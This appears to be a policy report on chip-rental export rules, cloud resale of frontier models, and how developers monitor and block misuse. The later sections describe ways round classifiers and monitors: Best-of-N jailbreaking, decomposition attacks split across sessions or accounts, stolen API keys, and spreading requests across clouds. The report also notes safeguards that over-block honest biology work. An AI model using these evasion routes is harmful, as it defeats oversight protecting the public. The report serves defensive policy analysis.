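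The rule regulates rentals through controls on the hardware and, as Robinson notes, doesn't declare cloud access itself to be an export. An American agency can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor, but its owner will want more chips, so the bureau can make the owner a record keeper, in Heim's terms, and to some extent an enforcer.

The bureau decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. This exemption implicitly requires a verifier, because someone has to confirm that a customer's chips are recommending products and not running a chatbot. Both are forms of inference, so the bill won't show which one the customer is running.

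Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips. The bureau considers these five countries likely places for diversion to China. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

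Some of this may end up in court. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as "significant but contestable". The bureau issued the rule without consulting the public first and is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091, which covered the weights of trained models. An American developer therefore no longer has to consider whether it needs a licence under that category to run its closed model in a foreign data centre. This changed little in practice, because the government had never enforced the control. But the repeal shows that the government now wants its leverage over hardware rather than weights, since on the same day it extended its controls on the machines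 that run the models.

Section 744.24, however, applies to goods that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover domestic rentals, such as a Chinese-owned company renting chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify that customer.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

To get a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. At 16 bits, the server version of the H100 has a rating of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758, so the 759th chip crosses the threshold. That is about 95 standard servers with eight chips each. With newer chips it takes fewer:

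| Chip | TPP | Chips that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Strongest chip eligible for case-by-case sale to China | Just under 21,000 | About 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

Two comparisons suggest that the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let many buyers outside China import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals for regulating large clusters often start at 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than 100 times the threshold's equivalent of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ at 16 bits.

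A company can train models on 758 H100s, but slowly. DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed for this purpose. That would take about five months on 758 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A company limited to this many chips can't train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, though it can easily fine-tune an open-weight one.

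The same chips could serve many users if they were used for inference. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 services on an average of about 1,814 H800s, which produced 168 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, 758 chips would produce about 70 billion tokens a day, or 70 million answers of a thousand tokens each. Many models of late 2026 are larger and write much longer answers, so the chips would serve fewer users now, but they could still support a substantial business or a very large number of automated attacks.

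Because the limit counts TPP rather than chips, a customer can't get around it by renting faster chips. But the limit doesn't account for better algorithms, which make each unit of computing power more useful every year. Section 744.24 sets a fixed number, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower their thresholds whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computing power than before.

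### Why checks designed for training fit inference badly

Regulators can require a report from anyone whose training run exceeds a set number of operations, because a run ends and its operations can be totalled. A threshold like this suits inference less well, since inference continues for as long as people use the model. A popular translation service will eventually pass any total, while a criminal who needs one good attack may never come close. The working attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 built cost about $1,000 each in computing power. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, that buys 500 chip-hours, or less than three days on a server with eight chips.

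The American threshold avoids part of this problem because it measures capacity rather than a running total. It applies equally to customers who rent a thousand H100s for inference and those who use them for training. But inference is easier to divide between providers. A company training one model at three sites has to connect them, and section 744.24 treats data centres as linked when they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. For inference, each site only needs its own copy of the weights. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, for a total of 2,100, without any provider crossing the threshold. Even if each provider kept accurate records, nobody would see the total unless the providers or the government compared them.

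Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. Goemans and colleagues point out that post-training takes more and more resources. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Making those attempts is inference, so a provider who looks for the steady pattern of older training methods may miss part of a training run. A report on training also would not reveal the ability that a weaker model gains from extra inference.

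The customer a compute provider checks is often not the person who uses the model. A company that rents 500 chips to host a model may serve 50,000 people, but the owner of the chips sees only one well-documented company. Identifying those people requires account checks by the hosting company. KYC for compute therefore works best against a large organisation that rents a lot of computing power in its own name, and worst against a small group that buys a little through an intermediary.

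### Privacy, cost and displacement

Cloud customers have good reason to dislike monitoring, even when it covers only billing records. A competitor can infer from the timing and size of a training run when a new model is coming, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power while developing their own models. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could monitor customers mostly with information they already hold, without looking at customers' data. That addresses the concern about privacy but not the one about competition. To address the second, a provider would need to keep the staff who see these records away from those who build its models.

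Section 744.24 is less intrusive than workload monitoring in that it mostly concerns who owns the customer. It still creates new files on customers, and Robinson warns that regulators, auditors and people suing the company may ask for them. If an operator relies on the exemption for recommender systems, or suspects that a customer is acting for someone else, it will also have to ask about the workload itself.

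Compliance costs will fall unevenly. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, predicted more compliance work for cloud and data centre operators in Southeast Asia. Supporters of KYC can argue that the threshold spares small customers, and that a provider can afford to check the ownership of a customer paying about $1.1 million a month, which is the cost of 758 H100s at $2 an hour each. This is convincing when a customer rents everything from one site in its own name, but less convincing for an operator with many sites, which has to work out whether the sites are linked and add up what related companies rent across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider keeping the machines for Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest. US-headquartered companies can avoid the new licences for the five countries, which puts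 a Malaysian provider at a disadvantage in its own country.

Customers could easily avoid a know-your-customer (KYC) duty that applied only to American cloud companies by going elsewhere, which is why Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt similar schemes. The 2026 rule reduces the need for those governments' consent, because a provider in any country that wants more American chips has to satisfy the company that ships them. The rule doesn't help with chips that China makes itself, and a refused customer has a stronger reason to buy those. To train a frontier model, that customer would need a great many of them with fast connections between them, but it can start running inference with whatever chips it can get and add more later.

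## Who is in charge when a model is sold through another company's cloud?

A cloud company that rents out bare servers doesn't know what its customers run on them. When it sells access to a finished model, it knows which model answers each request and may be able to read the requests too. But another company usually built the model and has its own rules about who may use it and for what. By November 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were each selling closed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

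### Who does what on each cloud

Anthropic's Claude is a useful example because customers can buy it from all three clouds or from Anthropic itself. Anthropic bills its direct customers, runs the model, looks for misuse and closes accounts. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does nearly all of this. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms and states that it has no access to prompts or answers on Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, with an exception for its strongest models. Google, like AWS, bills customers, sets usage limits and governs how data is handled, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

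Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's model service, pay for Claude through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates Claude there, even where it runs on Microsoft's machines. The strongest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. By contrast, Microsoft itself sells Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, though xAI has the right to enforce its own use policy against Microsoft's customers.

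| For Claude | Bought from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Whose staff review flagged prompts | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who can cut the customer off | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Microsoft or Anthropic |
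| Who sets the model's retirement date | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |

Customers with sensitive data often want the developer to see as little of it as possible. AWS recommends Bedrock over the version of Claude that Anthropic runs on AWS for organisations that need AWS alone to process their data or need certain US government security certifications. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) quoted someone whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow the use of Claude through Foundry. At that time, Anthropic's safety systems could send flagged content out of Azure for review. Anthropic now stores such content on Azure if the model runs there, but its staff still review it.

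### Who reads the prompts?

Who was in charge on Bedrock changed twice in 2026. In April, AWS described its misuse detection as fully automated. Programs called classifiers checked the traffic and sorted it by type of harm, and developers received at most anonymised statistics from them.

This changed in June with Claude Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The consultancy Securosis complained that without its neutrality, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the new policy.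 By October, AWS had taken over the human review and no longer shared the content with Anthropic.

Anthropic had good reason to want someone to keep the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each might look odd but harmless by itself. AWS can now compare requests on Bedrock, but it doesn't see attacks on Anthropic's direct service, so it may have to recognise a new technique on its own unless Anthropic describes it.

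The public documents are less clear about Google's cloud, where a customer can't be sure whether Anthropic's reviewers may read its prompts. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable data sharing with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's guidance, the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's contract terms still allow it to keep and review this data on any platform.

Google logs every prompt and answer for the models it labels "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allows its staff to read them when necessary. Companies that resell these models must put equivalent duties in their own customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them. This partly solves the problem of resellers, because Google gains rights against customers it has never dealt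 with.

The largest customers often get lighter monitoring. By default, Google doesn't log the prompts of customers with a master agreement, the kind of contract that big companies negotiate. This default doesn't cover models that Google labels "Advanced AI" or "Google Frontier Models". The only model with the "Frontier" label is Google's own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log what these customers send to that model, but by default its staff don't review the logs. Microsoft lets "managed customers" apply to modify the abuse monitoring of models it sells directly. A criminal would struggle to become one of these customers, but might steal the login of a company that already is one.

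Developers also keep some control over which customers are exempt from monitoring. On Bedrock, Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude Fable without having their data stored. Google also needs the developer's approval for such exemptions.

### Cutting off a customer or a model

When AWS suspects misuse on Bedrock, it emails the address on the customer's account and asks for an explanation. It may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. The developer may also be able to demand a suspension. In its contract terms for Bedrock, Anthropic (2024) reserved the right to "require that AWS suspend" a customer who violated its use policy, so Anthropic could make the decision but AWS had to carry it out. Customers also had to cooperate if Anthropic asked to verify their identity.

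The cloud platform and the developer both influence when a model is removed. The platform sets the date for routine retirements, and Anthropic warns that this date can differ from its own, so an old model might stay on sale at AWS or Google after Anthropic has stopped offering it. AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, except in cases such as an emergency or a legal requirement. A developer can bring about a much faster removal, as Anthropic did on June 12, 2026, when it asked AWS to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 for all users.

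### What happens to a misuse report?

Suppose criminals write extortion emails with an app that gets Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, through Bedrock. A security firm discovers this and sends Anthropic copies of the emails.

Anthropic searches its records and finds nothing, because the prompts never reached it. AWS may give a developer information about customers' use of its model, but not the content. For example, Anthropic might know that an account sent two million requests in a month, but it can't match an email to that number.

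So Anthropic forwards the report to AWS, which hasn't stored the prompts either, because storage isn't required for Claude Opus 4.8. If the criminals had used Claude Fable 5, AWS would have had up to 30 days of traffic to search, but a report that took five weeks to arrive would probably still have come too late.

If AWS can still work out which account was involved, it contacts the company that makes the app. Only that company can tell which of its users wrote the emails, and only if it keeps records. The company closes the user's account, and the user moves to another app that buys Claude from Google. AWS may tell Anthropic what happened but doesn't have to, and Google hears nothing unless somebody passes the information on.

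With a direct customer, Anthropic could search the traffic itself and contact the app's maker without going through AWS. It still couldn't search all of this traffic, because some direct customers also have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing from their use of its older models.

Better record-keeping could help. In Foundry, each answer includes identifiers that let support staff find the same request in both Microsoft's and Anthropic's systems. The identifiers are meant for troubleshooting, but an app's maker could include them in a misuse report, although the victim of an extortion email wouldn't have them.

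### Investor, landlord, distributor and competitor

Cloud companies also invest in the developers whose models they sell. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, published a staff report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all three were also developing their own AI models.

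The FTC's staff ordered the companies to hand over information about their contracts. The cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue. They also had varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* calls this "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor gets most of its money back as sales and keeps its shares.

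Each role gives the cloud company a different kind of leverage:

- An investor can offer or withhold money for the next round and may have a say in major decisions.
- A landlord controls the price of computing power and decides who gets the newest chips first. A developer can't quickly move a large training run elsewhere.
- A distributor has the contract with the customer, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud it also decides how long a model stays on sale.
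- A competitor can use what it learns in the other three roles. The FTC warned that such partnerships could reveal sensitive information, as well as lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

The combination could make misuse harder to deal with. If Anthropic wanted AWS to drop a large customer, it would be asking one of its main investors and suppliers to give up revenue. But developers have leverage too. AWS agreed in June to share customers' prompts with Anthropic, although keeping them private had been one of Bedrock's main attractions. A cloud company that has built data centres for one developer also needs that developer to stay. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion.

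The partnerships have become much less exclusive since the FTC's report. Days after it came out, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. It gave that up too in October 2025, in an agreement that left it with about 27% of OpenAI and a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure at that point, but by November 2026 AWS and Google were both selling OpenAI's closed models.

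Anthropic already sold Claude through both Amazon and Google, its two big cloud investors. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in stages and was Anthropic's main training partner. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. A month later, Microsoft began selling Claude as well (Microsoft, 2025). It also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure. Microsoft thus became an investor, cloud provider and distributor for both OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic.

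### One seller or several?

A model with one seller is easier to supervise. All the traffic passes through one company, which can apply one set of rules, and a customer who loses access can't get the same model from another seller.

When several companies sell the same developer's models, their rules for keeping traffic can differ. AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models only if its classifiers flag it, while Google keeps everything sent to the newest GPT models. Someone who expects to make hundreds of slightly suspicious requests would have a better chance of avoiding detection on AWS's Bedrock, because AWS doesn't keep unflagged requests for later comparison. An attacker could also split requests across platforms. If three platforms each receive 100 of 300 variations of a forbidden request, nobody can see the full set unless the companies compare records.

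The argument for selling a model through several clouds is that customers and the developer can both leave any one of them. A hospital that depends on Claude can switch clouds if its current one raises prices or suspends its account by mistake. A developer with three distributors can also refuse unreasonable demands from any of them. If it had only one, it might have to accept weaker misuse rules to keep its model on sale.

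Having several sellers seems preferable if they all apply the same minimum rules, because customers can still switch sellers and an attacker gains little by trying different ones. Developers can already set some of these rules by contract. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days of data storage for its strongest models on every platform, with exemptions for some customers, but this doesn't make AWS and Google compare what they store.

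### What have competition authorities done?

In the United States, the FTC's study changed no contracts. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chair days later, partly dissented from it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs still expected the new administration to look more closely at the AI sector, because Republicans had also called for tougher enforcement against big technology companies. But by August 2025, another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, had described the study's significance as uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

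Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the authority found that competition in the British cloud computing market was not working well, and recommended that the authority consider special powers over AWS and Microsoft. The group's concerns included fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical obstacles to switching providers.

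In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a status that would place extra duties on them. It aimed to finish in about a year. From January 12, 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, bans cloud companies from charging customers for switching providers.

Making it cheaper to switch clouds probably does little to help people who misuse models, because they have little data to move. At an assumed nine cents a gigabyte, a bank with a million gigabytes of records would pay $90,000 to move them, and that fee keeps it from switching. An attacker with 100,000 prompts of ten kilobytes each has one gigabyte to move and would pay nine cents. Rules that make the clouds' systems more compatible could even help prevent misuse, if the common format included an identifier for the end user.

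Competition policy and misuse control conflict over information sharing. To catch an attacker who uses three platforms, the companies need to tell each other about suspicious customers. But competition authorities have good reason to be wary when rivals exchange customer information, and a joint refusal to serve someone can look like an illegal boycott. The companies could share only attack techniques and the identities of suspended accounts, leaving out prices, sales and ordinary customers' prompts. They would probably want assurance from the authorities first. A suspended customer would also need a way to appeal, because one company's mistake could otherwise shut it out of all three clouds.

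## What can a developer see and stop through its API?

A developer that sells a model through its own API can check a request when it arrives, change or stop the answer, and study the records afterwards. Each measure catches something different, and most also hinder honest users.

### Before the model answers

Each request carries the customer's credential, a secret string called an API key. Checking the key costs honest users almost nothing, but anyone who steals a key looks like its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist hacker who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, who also paid for them. (Establishing who opened an account in the first place is a separate problem.)

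A developer can also set rate limits, which cap how much an account can send per minute. In May 2026, according to Ansari, Anthropic's limits ranged from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in the highest numbered one, or 72,000 to 5.76 million a day if used around the clock. A rate limit can slow down large-scale copying or a thief using a stolen key, but it applies to requests regardless of their content. It can also hold up an honest company on an unusually busy day.

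Classifiers do look at the content. They are smaller AI models that developers train, usually using written rules and artificial examples, to recognise dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model calculates anyway, so it screens all the traffic with very little extra computation. A second check, which takes more computation, examines only what the first one flags.

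The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. The earlier system added 23% to computing costs. The new one probably adds about 1%, because it costs a fortieth as much as an intermediate version that was about 50% more expensive than the earlier type. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the new system, testers found no single technique that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

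Even flagging 0.05% of requests affects many honest people. Suppose a developer receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier flags 5,000. Even if it catches all 100, 98% of the flagged requests are harmless. One flag may therefore justify blocking a request, but it's a poor reason to close an account.

### Refusing, rerouting and filtering

A request that passes the classifiers reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this training brittle, because people have found many ways to get harmful content out of trained models. The training also produces needless refusals, for example when a nurse asks which dose of a drug would be fatal.

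A developer can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works for the Claude Fable models. If a classifier flags a request about attacking computer systems, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it. Opus 5 takes over flagged requests about biology and some kinds of AI development. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Its apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to set up the switching themselves.

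Rerouting seems to have limited the help Claude gave one researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while working on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that the two models had provided mostly clerical help.

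This protection severely hindered honest biologists, because Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients can now ask about their lab results, but the model still isn't suitable for professional biology research.

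Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier should reach only the harmless requests in the margin. After a dispute with the US government about one such trick, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops it more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding work.

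The margin also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also charges for certain refusals, including those on biology, to make coordinated attacks on its classifiers more expensive.

Output filters check the answer as the model writes it, so they can catch a disguised request whose purpose becomes clear only from the reply. When Cunningham and colleagues had a classifier read answers together with the questions, testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, though the numbers were small (13 in the old system and 2 in the new one). Disguising a request can also make the model less useful. Two such techniques lowered a Claude model's score on a science test from 74%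 to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

A service that checks its answers can either hold each one back until the check is finished, which makes everyone wait, or start sending it and risk releasing something it can't recall (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, 2026).

### When defence and attack look the same

Suppose someone asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's login page. The hospital's security staff would use the answer to repair the page, and an extortionist would use it to break in. Both could send the same request, so a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

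Sometimes the person who reports security flaws to a company has also attacked it. One criminal in Anthropic's case studies had broken into two companies and extorted them, and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

Biology has the same difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In another of Anthropic's cases, the classifiers allowed someone to use Opus 5 to draft a grant application about genes that poxviruses use to disable the immune system. Deleting such a gene weakens the virus, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

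Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the good uses and block the bad ones in such fields, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, so two customers who ask the same question might get different answers.

### Should a developer keep the prompts?

A developer can judge a single request without storing it, but it needs records to spot misuse that unfolds over time or to investigate a complaint. In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It sent their requests through a service that stored no data, which hid the content from Anthropic. Some of the scientists worked at military institutions, and one project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

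The privacy case against logging is also strong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and companies send them unpublished code. Once a developer has stored this material, a government can ask for it. A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a legal order for it. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and notes that it's unclear how much monitoring existing privacy laws allow.

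Storing only flagged requests would protect most users' privacy, but it would often miss the misuse for which records are most needed, because no classifier flags the requests involved. It seems reasonable to store everything for a short time when the model could help cause a catastrophe, and to store much less for weaker models. Users would still have to trust the developer to limit who reads the records.

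### Harm spread over many requests

A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says the requests seemed "individually mundane", but they were part of an effort to get around European trade controls and supply what were probably government and defence customers. In what researchers call a decomposition attack, someone deliberately splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. A developer can't tell the purpose from any single request, and blocking all such requests would stop ordinary purchasing departments from using the model.

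A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of catching a harmful task that has been split up. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 artificial conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks. The better monitors scored 0.95 at distinguishing harmful split-up tasks from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The monitors did much worse at telling when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that runs from the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful to the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong. A warning at message 71 would come too late to protect the passwords, though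 it could still justify closing the account. On split-up tasks, all the monitors often gave their first warning outside the window.

The problem gets harder if the requests come from several accounts. If three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a dangerous program, they might belong to three strangers or to one person who will put the pieces together. Sun and colleagues prove that no rule based on the developer's records can tell the two cases apart, because the records are the same in both.

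How well a developer can still defend itself depends on its honest customers. If people who ask for such pieces usually have long-standing accounts, it can be stricter with new ones. If many honest customers are new too, stricter rules block them as well as the attackers. The share of honest requests that a defence blocks is:

*β = πM + (1 − π)B*

Here *π* is the share of honest requests that happen to ask for a relevant piece, *M* is the fraction of those that the defence blocks, and *B* is the fraction of all other honest requests that it blocks. Sun and colleagues capped *M* at 1% and *B* at 0.5%. If *π* were 5%, the developer could block up to 0.525% of honest requests under these caps, about ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's new weapons classifiers flagged. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks, and every one either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the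 caps.

Sun and colleagues assume an unusually careful attacker, who can always open accounts that nobody can connect. Real attackers often make mistakes. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers go beyond examining requests, by linking accounts more reliably, making new ones costly, or controlling how people use the answers.

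### What did monitoring catch in 2026?

When Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team finds suspicious activity, it investigates what the user was doing, tries to identify them, closes their accounts and uses the findings to improve the safeguards. Most bans can't involve this much work. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the six months before that (Anthropic, 2026).

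These totals don't distinguish dangerous users from other rule-breakers, so they don't show whether dangerous misuse grew at the same rate. Some bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. That rate doesn't show how many users who never appealed were also banned by mistake.

Anthropic has studied in detail a much smaller group of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough information about them, so they may not be typical.

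Anthropic's September misuse report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including spying, fraud, propaganda and weapons development. Only one case, which involved copying, used the Fable or Mythos models. This may be a sign that their stronger safeguards work, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds.

In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the group hid its aims and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

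Bans can also be short-lived. Anthropic closed the chikungunya platform's accounts in May, but its operator returned within days. The operator then changed the software to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each developer may therefore see only part of an attack, even with complete records. The paper's cases from February include romance scams and covert influence operations.

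Finally, a developer can retire a model. Retiring an old model with weak safeguards removes it for everyone, including customers who have built software around it and then have to test a replacement. This doesn't necessarily stop misuse. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher switched to Haiku 4.5.

### How ready are these tools, and against whom?

Ansari's September 2026 study covers most of these tools and several others. It sorts twenty mechanisms by purpose. Monitoring produces evidence about how people use a model, verification shows whether such evidence can be trusted, and enforcement limits what the model or its users can do. Ansari also rates how ready each one is, on a scale of four:

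- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three more years of work.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

| Purpose | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
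| Monitoring | Counting the tokens in each request; counting cached and reasoning tokens; recording which region handled a request; linking requests to accounts | Logging which parts of a model a request activates | None | Measuring energy and cost per request |
| Verification | Signing an agent's use of tools; reporting capability tests; logging the sources a model retrieves; showing the model's reasoning | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | Mathematical proof that a certain model gave an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer | None |
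| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension and shutdown | None | None | None |

A regulator couldn't simply rely on the fifteen already deployable. Output filters, for instance, differ between companies. AWS sells one that customers can adjust, Anthropic runs its own, OpenAI offers a free, optional checking service, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law requiring output filtering would have to specify which kind of filter it required.

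Ansari then asks how well each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability, up to that of a state, with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates as adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
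|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The twenty mechanisms work best against ordinary users with few resources, which is who companies designed them for. Seventeen are inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three (secure hardware, signatures on tool use and rate limits) give partial protection. Most of the mechanisms don't apply to a developer that misuses its own model.

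Ansari also judges that cloud platforms and marketplaces could use ten of the mechanisms as main levers, more than governments or international bodies could. Voluntary agreements among companies would have only one, which is showing the model's reasoning.

These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the weighting, it was only 0.53. With just seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

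The evidence on commercial readiness comes from four companies' documents, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full. Nobody independently checked the ratings for different adversaries, including the finding about states. That finding is still plausible, because a state that runs a model on its own servers can switch off the filters, ignore the limits and keep the logs to itself.

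## How far can account checks keep out barred users?

A person whose account is closed can open another within minutes. To keep that person out, the developer has to know something that stays the same from one account to the next, such as who the person is, where they live or who owns their employer. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could both ask users for a passport, and Anthropic barred companies because of who owned them.

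### What can each check establish?

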